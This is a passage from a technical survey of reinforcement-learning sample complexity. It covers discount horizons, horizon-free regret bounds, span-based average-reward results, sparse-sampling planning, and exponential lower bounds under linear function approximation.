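The trouble comes from noise inside a maximum, and variance reduction is one way to reduce that noise. It estimates a fixed reference quantity accurately from a large batch of samples, then uses individual noisy samples only for the small difference between the reference and the current estimate. Li and colleagues credit Wainwright with a 2019 variance-reduced form of Q-learning that needs $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ samples, up to logarithmic factors. The guarantee covers only $\varepsilon$ below 1. At $\gamma=0.99$ that means errors of less than 1% of the largest possible value, so the guarantee doesn't apply when the dataset is small and a 10% error would be acceptable.

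Other modifications of Q-learning have weaker theoretical support. Speedy Q-learning, from 2011, uses twice the memory and computation of plain Q-learning, and its proven data requirement grows with the fourth power of the effective horizon, the same rate that Li and colleagues later proved for the plain version. As of 2021, no one had proved that double Q-learning, a popular variant designed to counter overestimation, needs less data than plain Q-learning.

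The main reason to use a model-free method is that it needs less memory. With 10,000 states and 10 actions, a table of action values has 100,000 entries, while a full transition table has a billion. (An estimated model can be smaller, since $N$ samples from a state-action pair can include at most $N$ different next states, but $N$ is large at long horizons.) According to Chen and colleagues, it remains an important open question whether a model-free method can match the plug-in method's use of data at every accuracy while using less memory. The lower bound for plain Q-learning doesn't answer this, because it applies only to that algorithm.

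### From 0.9 to 0.99

Raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the discount horizon ten times as long. How much more data this requires depends on whether $\varepsilon$ stays fixed or grows with the values. The table gives the number of samples per state-action pair, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method and accuracy target | $\gamma=0.9$ | $\gamma=0.99$ | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
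| Plug-in, $\varepsilon=1$ at both discounts | $10^3$ | $10^6$ | 1,000 times |
| Q-learning, $\varepsilon=1$ at both discounts | $10^4$ | $10^8$ | 10,000 times |
| Plug-in, $\varepsilon$ = 10% of the largest possible value | $10^3$ | $10^4$ | 10 times |
| Q-learning, $\varepsilon$ = 10% of the largest possible value | $10^4$ | $10^6$ | 100 times |

In the last two rows, $\varepsilon$ rises from 1 at $\gamma=0.9$ to 10 at $\gamma=0.99$, so $1/\varepsilon^2$ falls by a factor of 100. This cancels the growth from two powers of the horizon.

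The figures for Q-learning are less certain than those for the plug-in method. The upper bound contains a factor of $\log^4T$, which grows 16-fold between $10^4$ and $10^8$ iterations, while logarithmic factors reduce the lower bound. The hundredfold increase also relies on a recent improvement. For $\varepsilon$ above 1, the original bound by Li and colleagues falls only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, which would make the increase 1,000-fold. Chen and colleagues extended the $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate to the full range. The matching lower bound concerns the mean squared error and requires $T$ to be at least of order $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. Holding $\varepsilon$ at a fixed share of the largest value puts $T$ at the edge of that condition, so the lower bound supports the 10,000-fold increase more firmly than the hundredfold one.

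The right comparison depends on which mistakes the designer wants to avoid. Suppose a bad policy loses 0.1 of reward at every step. Its total loss is 1 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 10 at $\gamma=0.99$, so the mistake becomes easier to detect as the horizon grows, and an $\varepsilon$ that grows in proportion to the values is still accurate enough to rule it out. A mistake made only once, such as taking a reward of 1 now instead of 2 four steps later, loses less than 1 however long the horizon is. To guarantee that the policy avoids a mistake of that size, the learner must keep $\varepsilon$ fixed while the values grow tenfold, and in the worst case it needs the full 1,000 or 10,000 times as much data.

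## Proofs for very long and endless tasks

When the learner only has to come within a fixed percentage of the largest possible value, the plug-in method needs ten times as many samples per state-action pair for a discount horizon ten times as long. An episodic learner might need no more episodes for the longer task, because an episode that lasts ten times as long also contains ten times as many transitions. So a long task isn't obviously harder to learn than a short one if the total reward in an episode can't exceed 1 and theorists count episodes instead of transitions.

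The benchmark is the contextual bandit, an episodic task with $H=1$. The learner sees a random state, picks one action, receives a reward and starts again. Even here, learning an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy takes on the order of $SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, and any learner has worst-case regret of order at least $\sqrt{SAK}$ over $K$ episodes.

Jiang and Agarwal (2018), in *Open Problem*, pointed out that the known upper bounds barely depended on the horizon, and suspected that a technical assumption was hiding the difficulty of long tasks. Most proofs relied on the assumption that the reward is at most $1/H$ per step. This keeps the total at or below 1, but it rules out tasks in which the agent works for 999 steps without reward and receives 1 on the last. Jiang and Agarwal proposed to cap only the total, and conjectured that the number of episodes would then have to grow polynomially with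 $H$. They had some reason to think so, since moving the best earlier bounds to the weaker assumption multiplies their leading term by $H^2$, or a million at $H=1{,}000$, according to Li, Wang and Yang (2021) in *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning*.

In 2020 Wang and colleagues disproved the conjecture with an algorithm that needs only $\log^3 H$ times a polynomial in $S$, $A$ and $1/\varepsilon$ episodes.

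### Why the episode length cancels

A rough version of the variance argument for discounted problems shows why. Fix a policy, and let $\sigma_h^2$ be the variance of the next state's value at step $h$. On average, these variances add up to the variance of the episode's total reward, which is at most 1/4 because the total lies between 0 and 1. If the learner has $N_h$ samples of the state-action pair that the agent meets at step $h$, the error at that step is about $\sigma_h/\sqrt{N_h}$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the errors over the whole episode add up to at most

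$$\sum_{h=1}^H\frac{\sigma_h}{\sqrt{N_h}}\;\le\;\sqrt{\sum_{h=1}^H\sigma_h^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{h=1}^H\frac{1}{N_h}}.$$

Suppose the learner has run this policy for $n$ episodes, and the policy visits some pair $m$ times per episode. The learner has $nm$ samples of that pair. Each of the $m$ visits adds $1/(nm)$ to the second sum, so together they add $1/n$, however large $m$ is. With $SA$ pairs, the sum is at most $SA/n$, and the error is at most about $\sqrt{SA/n}$. Setting this bound equal to $\varepsilon$ gives $n=SA/\varepsilon^2$, the same rate as for the bandit.

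The cancellation depends on the task being time-homogeneous. If the transition probabilities differ from step to step, data from step 3 contains no information about step 4. There are then $SAH$ rows to estimate instead of $SA$, and an episode supplies at most one sample for each step. The second sum becomes $SAH/n$, and the learner needs

$$\frac{SAH}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes. This agrees with the rate of $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ that Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, gives for step-dependent tasks with rewards of up to 1 per step. Values there can reach $H$, so capping the total at 1 shrinks $\varepsilon$ by a factor of $H$ and removes two of the three powers. The corresponding regret is of order $\sqrt{SAHK}$, as Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2024) report in *Horizon-Free Regret for Linear Markov Decision Processes*.

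With 10 states, 2 actions, $H=1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the two formulas give 2,000 episodes for a time-homogeneous task and 2 million for a step-dependent one. Adding the step number to the state makes the transition probabilities the same at every step, but it also turns 10 states into 10,000, so it doesn't avoid the larger episode count.

### Removing the last logarithm

The rough calculation assumes, among other things, that the policy under evaluation also collected the data, whereas a learner has to compare policies that it has never run. Wang and colleagues handled this by reusing samples from some policies to evaluate others. They showed that the number of episodes needed to evaluate every policy on a finite list grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. They then constructed a list that contains a near-optimal policy for every possible MDP by rounding rewards and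 transition probabilities to a grid that becomes finer as $H$ grows. The length of the list is therefore a power of $H$, which contributes one of the logarithms. Searching such a list is computationally infeasible for all but tiny problems.

*Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?* (2020) made the method practical to compute. Its algorithm plans with an estimated model and adds a bonus to the value of pairs with few samples, which encourages the agent to try them. The regret is of order $\sqrt{SAK}+S^2A$, multiplied by powers of $\log H$. Going from a thousand steps to a million only doubles $\log H$, so the dependence on $H$ was already small enough for most purposes. Extremely long episodes remained an open theoretical question. If $H=2^K$, then $\log H$ is proportional to $K$, and the bound no longer rules out losing all the available reward in every episode.

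Li, Wang and Yang were the first to remove $H$ completely from the number of episodes needed. Their method uses $(SA)^{O(S)}/\varepsilon^5$ episodes, which is exponential in the number of states. With a generative model, the count falls to about $S^6A^4/\varepsilon^3$ batches of $H$ queries each. The problem is hard partly because the best policy may have to change as the deadline approaches, and the number of such policies grows exponentially with $H$. In one of their examples, an agent can stay in a state and earn $1/H$ per step, or leave for a reward of 1 and never earn anything again. The best plan is to stay until the last step and then leave, for a total of $2-1/H$. A policy that always takes the same action in the same state earns 1, and one that leaves with a fixed probability at each step earns at most about 1.3 when $H$ is large.

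Zhang, Ji and Du (2022), in *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, reduced the dependence on $S$ to a polynomial, with regret of order $\sqrt{S^9A^3K}$. They traced one of the logarithms to the way samples accumulate. If a learner starts with no data, successive visits to a state-action pair add terms of $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\cdots$ to the regret, which sum to about $\ln N$ after $N$ visits, and $N$ can be as large as $KH$. If the learner already has $N_1$ samples, the sum is only about $\ln(N/N_1)$. Their algorithm therefore first travels to each pair and spends the rest of the episode collecting as many samples of it as possible. Once $N_1$ is comparable to the number of visits possible in one episode, $N/N_1$ depends on the number of episodes and no longer on their length.

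The other logarithm comes from planning. Optimal values depend on the number of steps left, so the planner uses the same row of estimated transition probabilities with $H$ different tables of values, and the row must be accurate for all of them. Making it likely that all $H$ resulting estimates are accurate at once adds a factor of $\log H$ to the amount of data needed. Requiring every entry of the row to be accurate avoids this factor but adds a factor of $S$ instead.

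*Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids both factors by using the fact that a state's optimal value never rises as the deadline approaches. This holds because rewards are never negative, so an extra step can't lower the optimal value. Suppose there are 10 states and the proof rounds every value down to a multiple of 0.01. Each state's rounded value can then fall at most 100 times during an episode, so there are at most 1,001 different tables of rounded values, whether $H$ is ten thousand or ten billion.

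Rounding causes a problem of its own, because it can create variance. Values of 0.4999 and 0.5001 are almost identical, but they round down to 0.49 and 0.50. Zhou and colleagues therefore round only the values that are far from the average next value, and bound the variance from the others separately. This second bound also relies on monotone values. The proof tracks a quantity that starts at no more than $2S$ and falls, on average, by at least the gap between the value the agent reaches and the value it expected. The gaps over an entire episode therefore add up to at most $2S$ on average. The resulting algorithm has a regret of order

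$$\sqrt{SAK}+S^8A^3,$$

with no dependence on $H$ at all. For a large enough number of episodes, this matches the bandit rate up to logarithms of $S$, $A$, $K$ and $1/\delta$.

### How many episodes it takes to matter

Here, "large enough" means a very large $K$. For $S=10$ and $A=2$, ignoring constants and logarithms, the second term is $8\times10^8$, and $\sqrt{20K}$ doesn't overtake it until $K$ is about $3\times10^{16}$. Running that many episodes would take roughly a thousand years at a million per second. Before $8\times10^8$ episodes, the bound is uninformative because no learner can lose more than 1 per episode.

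The older bound with its factors of $\log H$ is far better at any realistic scale. Its second term is $S^2A=200$, which the leading term overtakes after 2,000 episodes. Even at $H=10^6$, the new bound doesn't become the smaller of the two until at least $2\times10^{14}$ episodes. Counting the episodes needed for a policy within $\varepsilon=0.1$ of optimal gives the same picture:

| Result | Episodes needed | With $S=10$, $A=2$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ |
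|---|---|---|
| *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?* | $SA/\varepsilon^2+S^2A/\varepsilon$, times powers of $\log H$ | 4,000, times powers of $\log H$ |
| Li, Wang and Yang | $(SA)^{O(S)}/\varepsilon^5$ | $10^{18}$, if the exponent is exactly $S$ |
| Zhang, Ji and Du | $S^9A^3/\varepsilon^2$ | $8\times10^{11}$ |
| Zhou and colleagues | $SA/\varepsilon^2+S^8A^3/\varepsilon$ | $8\times10^9$ |

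These are upper bounds, so the algorithms may do much better than the bounds in the table. Zhou and colleagues leave open whether the $S^8A^3$ term can be removed. A proof that every algorithm needs a second term larger than $SA$, say $S^{1.1}A$, would show that MDPs are harder than bandits at moderate amounts of data, even though both have the same rate in the long run.

All of these results count episodes rather than steps. An episode of a million steps still takes a thousand times as long to run as an episode of a thousand steps. The proofs show that a longer horizon doesn't also force the learner to run more episodes.

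### Endless tasks and the case against discounting

Some tasks, such as controlling the temperature of a data centre or managing the stock of a warehouse, are not divided into episodes. The usual approach to them is to discount future rewards. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* that discounting is a mistake whenever the agent uses function approximation.

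The argument starts from the definition of an optimal policy as one whose discounted value is at least as high as any other policy's in every state. Such a policy always exists when policies are stored in a table. But a neural network with limited capacity can represent only some policies, and perhaps none of them is best in every state.

For example, suppose an agent alternates between two states, $x$ and $y$, whatever it does, and its function approximator represents them identically, so it must take the same action in both. Going left gives a reward of 0.95 in $x$ and 0 in $y$, while going right gives 0 in $x$ and 1 in $y$. At $\gamma=0.9$, always going left has a value of 5.00 from $x$ and 4.50 from $y$, and always going right has a value of 4.74 from $x$ and 5.26 from $y$. Neither policy is better in both states, so the definition doesn't determine which is better overall.

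The obvious repair is to average the values over states, but then someone has to choose the weights. Weighting by where the agent starts gives a definite answer. Naik and colleagues object that a long-lived agent may never return to its starting state, so the start shouldn't determine how it behaves for ever. They prefer to weight each state by the fraction of time $d_\pi(s)$ that the agent spends there under the policy $\pi$. With these weights, the discount drops out:

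$$\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,V^\pi_\gamma(s)=\frac{\rho^\pi}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\rho^\pi$ is the average reward per step. The reason is that if the agent's state follows the distribution $d_\pi$ now, it also follows $d_\pi$ at every later step, so the expected reward is $\rho^\pi$ each time. In the example, the agent spends half its time in each state. Going left scores $(5.00+4.50)/2=4.75$ and going right scores 5.00, which are ten times their average rewards of 0.475 and 0.5. Every other discount ranks the two policies in the same order, so one might as well maximise the average reward directly.

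Q-learning picks the action with the highest discounted value in each state separately, rather than maximising this weighted average, and that choice depends on $\gamma$. A discounted algorithm therefore doesn't maximise average reward at every $\gamma$. Naik and colleagues illustrate this with a version of the earlier choice between A (1 now) and B (2 four steps later), in which both options bring the agent back to the same place after five steps. B has twice the average reward, but a discounted planner takes A whenever $\gamma$ is below 0.841.

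Discounting can still lead to the best policy if $\gamma$ is close enough to 1. In the example with $x$ and $y$, going right is better from both states once $\gamma$ exceeds 0.95. More generally, every finite MDP has a policy, called Blackwell optimal, that is optimal at every discount above some critical value. This policy also maximises the average reward. Naik and colleagues accept the theorem but raise two practical objections. Most algorithms that learn discounted values become unstable as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and the critical discount depends on transition probabilities that the learner doesn't know. The critical discount can also be arbitrarily close to 1. If going left gave a reward of 0.999 instead of 0.95, the threshold in the example would rise to 0.999.

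The title of their paper seems too strong. Discounted value from a fixed starting distribution is a valid objective function, and their complaint is that it's the wrong one for a task that never ends. Their point about the critical discount is stronger, but it concerns finding an exactly optimal policy. In the modified example, an agent that wrongly goes left loses only 0.0005 per step, so a learner that can tolerate a small loss doesn't need to know the critical discount.

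### Solving an average-reward task with a discount

To keep the average loss to at most $\varepsilon$ per step, $\gamma$ must be close enough to 1, and how close depends on the span $\mathrm{sp}$, the gap in long-run relative value between the best and worst starting states. We assume that the MDP is weakly communicating, which means that the agent can travel between any two states, except for some that it eventually leaves for good under every policy. The best average reward $\rho^*$ is then the same from every starting state.

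A policy that is optimal for average reward satisfies $r_t=\rho^*+h(s_t)-h(s_{t+1})$ on average, where $h$ is the relative value. In the discounted sum of these rewards, most of the $h$ terms cancel, leaving $h(s_0)$ minus a weighted average of later values of $h$. This difference can't be below $-\mathrm{sp}$, so for every state

$$V^*_\gamma(s)\ge\frac{\rho^*}{1-\gamma}-\mathrm{sp}.$$

Now let $\pi$ be a policy within $\varepsilon_\gamma$ of optimal in the discounted problem. Its value is at least $\rho^*/(1-\gamma)-\mathrm{sp}-\varepsilon_\gamma$ in every state. Averaging over the states in proportion to the time that $\pi$ spends there turns the left-hand side into $\rho^\pi/(1-\gamma)$, by the identity from Naik and colleagues. Therefore

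$$\rho^\pi\ge\rho^*-(1-\gamma)(\mathrm{sp}+\varepsilon_\gamma).$$

Choosing $\varepsilon_\gamma=\mathrm{sp}$ and $1-\gamma=\varepsilon/(2\,\mathrm{sp})$ makes the loss at most $\varepsilon$ per step. With a span of 10 and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the discount is 0.9995 and the discount horizon is 2,000 steps. This is only a guidance discount, since the task itself has none. The discounted values can reach 2,000 and the learner only has to get within 10 of the best value, so this method needs a guarantee for the discounted problem that holds when the allowed error is large.

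Inserting these choices into the cubic rate for discounted problems gives

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon_\gamma^2}=\frac{8\,SA\,\mathrm{sp}}{\varepsilon^3}$$

transitions, up to constants and logarithms. Wang and colleagues obtained this rate in 2022 (a different group from the authors of the 2020 refutation). Zurek and Chen (2024), in *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs*, improved it to

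$$\frac{SA\,\mathrm{sp}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

with essentially the same algorithm and a better proof. In the example with a span of 10, the formulas give 80 million samples per pair for the old rate and 400,000 for the new one, if one keeps the factors that come from the choice of $\gamma$.

The improvement comes from the variance of the total discounted reward. The cubic rate allows this to be as large as $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, as if one piece of bad luck could cost the agent its whole future. In a weakly communicating MDP the agent can recover, and a bad state costs it no more than about the span. Zurek and Chen divide time into blocks of $\mathrm{sp}$ steps. The rewards inside a block add up to at most $\mathrm{sp}$, and the value of the state at the end of it also varies by about $\mathrm{sp}$, so each block contributes a variance of order $\mathrm{sp}^2$. About $1/((1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{sp})$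 blocks fit into the discount horizon. The total variance is therefore of order $\mathrm{sp}/(1-\gamma)$, and one factor of the discount horizon in the data requirement becomes a factor of the span:

$$\frac{SA\,\mathrm{sp}}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon_\gamma^2}.$$

This holds when the span is no larger than the discount horizon. The proof must also bound the span of the policy that the learner computes from data, which might be much larger than that of the optimal policy. Zurek and Chen show that it exceeds the optimal policy's span by at most an amount comparable to the estimation error, which the same argument bounds.

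This is consistent with the cubic lower bound, in which an adversary can adjust the self-looping state to each $\gamma$. A designer who tunes $\gamma$ on one task faces the same MDP throughout. If that MDP's span is 10, raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the data requirement 100-fold at a fixed $\varepsilon_\gamma$ of 1, compared with 1,000-fold in the worst case. If the error may instead be 10% of the largest possible value at each discount, the formula gives 1,000 samples per pair in both cases.

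### Mistakes that the agent can't undo

The span is not enough to describe MDPs in which a choice can be irreversible. Zurek and Chen give an example with two actions. The first leads to a reward of 0.5 per step forever. The second gives a reward of 1 per step for $T$ steps on average, after which the agent enters a state with zero reward and stays there. The span of the optimal policy is zero, because the zero-reward state has a lower average reward but no relative disadvantage beyond that. Yet the learner needs on the order of $T$ samples to see the transition to that state once. Even a planner that knows every probability prefers the second action until the discount horizon is about $T$ steps, which for $T=1{,}000$ means a discount factor of about 0.999.

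For general MDPs, Zurek and Chen therefore add a second quantity $B$, the longest expected time that any policy can spend in states it eventually leaves for good. The number of transitions becomes $SA(B+\mathrm{sp})/\varepsilon^2$, and they prove a lower bound that matches this up to logarithmic factors. All of this requires a generative model, because an agent that has to learn by acting may fall into the bad state on its first attempt, after which more experience will not help it.

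### Span, diameter and prior knowledge

In *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, Zurek and Chen sharpened the rate for weakly communicating MDPs to $SA\,\mathrm{sp}\log(SA/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$, counting any span below 1 as 1, and showed that no learner with non-adaptive sampling can improve on it by more than a constant. Their discount depends on the number $n$ of samples per pair:

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}=\sqrt{\frac{n\,\mathrm{sp}}{\log(8SA/\delta)}}.$$

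A learner with a hundred times as much data should therefore plan with a discount horizon ten times as long. With $SA=1{,}000$, a span of 10 and $\delta=0.05$, the horizon is about 580 steps at 400,000 samples per pair and about 5,800 steps at 40 million.

They also analysed the plug-in method without a discount, which finds the policy with the best average reward in the estimated model. If several policies tie, it has to pick one with the best relative values. Its rate is $SA\,D\log(SA/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$, where $D$ is the diameter, the expected travel time by the quickest route between the two states that are furthest apart. The diameter is never smaller than the span and may be far larger. For example, a remote state that takes a million steps to reach, but gives the same reward as everywhere else, raises the diameter to a million. It hardly affects the span, because starting there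 loses the agent no reward. An example in earlier work by Zurek and Chen shows that the undiscounted method can't always achieve the span rate, at least when $n$ is much smaller than $D$. Using a discount can therefore reduce the amount of data needed, even though the task itself has no discount.

The undiscounted method has the advantage of needing no prior information about the task. The formula for $\gamma$ requires the span or an upper bound on it, and a learner usually knows neither. It can't simply estimate the span first. For any number of samples $n$ and any $T$, Zurek and Chen construct two MDPs with four states and one action, with spans of 1 and $T$, that no test can reliably distinguish using $n$ samples per state-action pair. Tuynman and colleagues (2024), in *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge*, reached a similar conclusion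 and estimated the diameter instead, which gives a rate of about $SA\,D/\varepsilon^2$.

It turned out that the learner can choose a good discount without estimating the span. Zurek and Chen (2025), in *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL*, call their method horizon calibration:

1. Estimate the transition probabilities from $n$ samples per pair.
2. Plan with every discount horizon between $\sqrt n$ and $n$ that is a power of 2. With a million samples there are ten of these.
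3. For each resulting policy, compute a lower bound on its average reward. This is $1-\gamma$ times its lowest estimated value, minus a penalty that grows with the spread of its estimated values.
4. Keep the policy with the highest lower bound.

This achieves the $SA\,\mathrm{sp}/\varepsilon^2$ rate up to logarithmic factors and also gives a guaranteed minimum for the chosen policy's average reward. The learner only needs a policy that provably does well, and it can find one without determining which of the two indistinguishable MDPs it is in.

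A variant that penalises the span directly can need even fewer samples when a simple policy is nearly as good as the best one. Suppose $\varepsilon=0.1$ and the optimal policy has a span of 10,000. The usual rate then requires about a million samples per pair. If another policy has a span of 10 and loses 0.05 per step, the variant needs about $10/0.05^2=4{,}000$.

Model-free methods again have weaker guarantees. Zhang and Xie's 2023 bound is the best for Q-learning in Zurek and Chen's comparisons. Its leading term is $SA\,\mathrm{sp}^2/\varepsilon^2$, which is worse than the model-based rate by a factor of the span. A version of Q-learning that needs no prior knowledge has a bound that grows with the eighth power of both $1/\varepsilon$ and a mixing time, which measures how long the starting state's influence lasts under the slowest-mixing policy. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove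 that Q-learning needs this much data.

Without a generative model, not knowing the span does make learning harder. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) proves that an online learner that doesn't know the span must incur initial regret of order $\mathrm{sp}^2SA$ before it can reach the optimal rate. The proof compares an MDP in which it takes a long time to reach a reward of 1 per step with one whose span is only 1/2. To do well in the first, the learner has to keep exploring for a long time, which is wasted effort in the second. If it knew that the span was at most 1/2, it could rule out the first MDP and stop exploring early.

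Tuynman and colleagues show that no online algorithm can find an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy from $SA\,\mathrm{sp}/\varepsilon^2$ transitions in every MDP, even if it knows the span. Boone and Zhang proved in 2024 that low regret is possible without knowing the span, but according to Zurek and Chen, their guarantee appears to require at least $S^{40}A^{20}\,\mathrm{sp}^{10}$ steps before it reaches the optimal rate. With 10 states, 2 actions and a span of 10, that is about $10^{56}$ steps.

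## Proofs for problems too large to tabulate

Every bound so far contains $S$, the number of states, which makes it useless for an agent that sees images or text. A greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels can take about $10^{17{,}000}$ different values, and a passage of 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about $10^{470}$. A learner will never see most of these states. It can either plan from its current state and ignore nearly all the others, or use function approximation to apply what it learns in visited states to unvisited ones.

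### Planning from the current state only

Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, took the first option. Their algorithm, sparse sampling, uses a generative model to choose one action for one state. From the current state it draws $C$ random next states for each of the $A$ actions, then $C$ next states per action from each of those, and so on down to a depth of $L$ steps. It values the states at the bottom at zero and works back up:

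$$\hat Q_\ell(s,a)=r(s,a)+\frac{\gamma}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\max_{a'}\hat Q_{\ell-1}(s'_i,a'),\qquad \hat Q_0=0.$$

The agent takes the action with the highest estimate and builds a new tree at the next state. With two actions, three samples per action and a depth of 4, one decision takes $6+36+216+1{,}296=1{,}554$ calls to the simulator. A depth of 8 takes about two million.

The number of states doesn't enter this count. Like the plug-in method, sparse sampling only needs the average value of the next state, however many next states are possible. The errors also stay under control on the way up. If the estimates one level down are off by at most $D$, and sampling adds an error of at most $\lambda$, the new estimate is off by at most $\gamma(\lambda+D)$. After $L$ levels, with rewards between 0 and 1, the error is therefore at most

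$$\frac{\gamma\lambda}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma^L}{1-\gamma}.$$

The last term is the error from ignoring everything beyond depth $L$. To keep it small, $L$ has to grow at least in proportion to the discount horizon, and the number of calls is about $(AC)^L$, which is impractical at ordinary discounts. For two actions, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the formulas of Kearns and colleagues give a depth of 79 and about $5\times10^{10}$ samples per action, or $10^{872}$ calls for a single decision. Sampling less at deeper levels reduces the number of calls to roughly its square root, which is still impractical.

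Without further assumptions, the number of calls needed must grow exponentially with the horizon in the worst case. Kearns and colleagues prove this with a binary tree in which each action leads to a new state and only one leaf, chosen at random, has a reward of 1. At $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 229 steps away is worth 0.1 at the root, and finding it takes on the order of $2^{229}$ calls (about $10^{69}$). This is consistent with the bounds for finite problems because the tree has about that many states.

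Real problems are rarely this bad, since different plans often lead to similar places. *Graph Sparse Sampling* (Lev-Yehudi and Indelman, 2026) uses this by drawing one shared set of next states at each depth, instead of a separate set for every action at every node. To estimate an action's value, the planner averages over the shared set, giving more weight to states the action is more likely to reach. With 1,000 states per layer, 10 actions and a depth of 50, it draws about 50,000 states and computes about 500 million weights. Doubling the depth at a fixed layer width doubles the computation, whereas doubling the depth of a tree roughly squares its size.

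Lev-Yehudi and Indelman prove that a number of samples polynomial in the planning depth is enough, provided that the shared states overlap sufficiently with the states each action would reach. The proof also requires some regularity conditions, and the basic version of their method must compute transition probabilities, which many simulators can't provide. In the binary tree, no two actions lead to the same state, so sharing states doesn't reduce the number of samples needed, and the exponential lower bound still holds.

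### An exact representation is not enough

The second option is to describe each state and action by a list of $d$ numbers, its features $\phi(s,a)$, and to hope that the optimal action values are a weighted sum of them:

$$Q^*(s,a)=\phi(s,a)\cdot\theta.$$

If this holds exactly, the solution consists of $d$ unknown weights. In a one-step task, ordinary regression finds them from a number of samples polynomial in $d$, regardless of the number of states. One might expect an $H$-step task to need more samples by a factor of perhaps a few powers of $H$.

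Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, proved that this is false. Even with a generative model, any planner that reliably acts near-optimally needs, in the worst case, at least about

$$\min\left(2^{cd},\,2^{cH}\right)$$

queries, for some constant $c>0$. Their example hides one good action among a huge number of bad ones. A space with many dimensions has room for exponentially many directions that are almost perpendicular to each other, and Weisz and colleagues give each action its own direction. The unknown weights $\theta$ point in the direction of the secret action. The task then works as follows:

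- The secret action pays a reward immediately, after which nothing else in the episode pays. The reward is largest at the first step and shrinks the longer the agent waits.
- Any other action pays nothing and leads one level deeper into a tree, except that repeating an earlier action ends the game.
- At the last step the wrong actions can also pay. Their average reward depends on the angle between their direction and the secret one, so it contains a clue, but it is exponentially small in $H$.

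The features grow towards the start of the episode at the rate needed to keep $Q^*$ exactly linear. They are the same whichever action is secret, so a planner can't use them to identify it. The planner must either find the secret action by chance or query the last step often enough to detect the tiny rewards. With 3,000 features and 50 steps, the example has about 15 billion actions. The constants in the proof imply that a planner needs at least 150 million queries on average to pick the right first action about 72% of the time.

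Regression can fail even when $Q^*$ is linear in the features, because errors can grow from step to step. Least-squares value iteration starts at the last step, fits a linear function to the rewards, and uses the fitted values as targets for the step before. The fitted values are slightly wrong, so targets built from them need not be linear in the features. In the analysis by Weisz and colleagues, each regression can multiply the error by up to $2+\sqrt{2d}$. With $d=8$ features, that is a factor of 6 per step, or about 60 million over ten steps. Their guarantee for this method therefore requires about $H^5(2d)^{H+1}/\varepsilon^2$ queries.

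For any fixed discount of at least 2/3, the lower bound is still exponential in $d$, even though the discount horizon at 2/3 is only three steps. Sparse sampling doesn't avoid the exponential dependence, because the number of samples it needs grows with the number of actions, which is exponential in $d$ here. The difficulty does depend on noise, although the only randomness in the hard example is in the rewards at the last step. Wen and Van Roy showed in 2013 that if $Q^*$ is exactly linear and transitions and rewards are both deterministic, a learner can limit its suboptimal episodes to at most $d$.

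### When every mistake is costly

The secret action in that example has only a tiny advantage at the last step. If instead the best action in every state beats the second-best by at least some fixed amount, a planner with a generative model can solve the problem with polynomially many samples. It estimates the last step accurately enough to identify the best action in every state, and because it then acts optimally at that step, no error passes back to the step before.

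Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021), in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, show that an online learner can't do this. Their MDP has one state for each action, plus a terminal state. One action is secretly the correct one. Taking any other action moves the agent to that action's state with a probability between 1/6 and 1/2, and otherwise ends the episode. The learner can identify the secret action only by taking it or by seeing the rewards at step $H$. If $H=31$, the chance of reaching the last step is less than one in a billion per episode. The gap between the best and second-best action is at least 1/24 in every state, but the learner almost never reaches the step where it could use this gap.

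A simulator can put the agent at step 31 directly, so learning with one takes exponentially less data than learning online in this example. In the tabular setting, by contrast, the best known rates for finite MDPs are nearly the same with and without a simulator. Hard-to-reach states only partly explain the lower bound. Wang and colleagues modify the example so that some policy reaches every state with certainty, and the lower bound still holds because finding that policy requires the secret action. They show that a polynomial amount of data is enough if they also restrict how unevenly the errors or the features can vary across the states that a policy visits.

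Both lower bounds need enormous numbers of actions. In the example by Wang and colleagues, the number of nearly perpendicular directions is about $e^{d/288}$, where $d$ is the number of features, so a billion actions require about 6,000 features. A video game with 18 actions has too few for this problem to arise, but a system that chooses whole sentences might have enough.

### Enough data but too much computing

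Later work reduced the number of actions. *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) reports that the exponential lower bound on samples also holds when the number of actions is only polynomial in $d$, if the learner sees features only for states it has sampled. When the number of actions is a small constant and both $V^*$ and $Q^*$ are linear, polynomially many samples are enough. But Kane and colleagues prove that the computation can still take exponential time, even with three actions and deterministic transitions.

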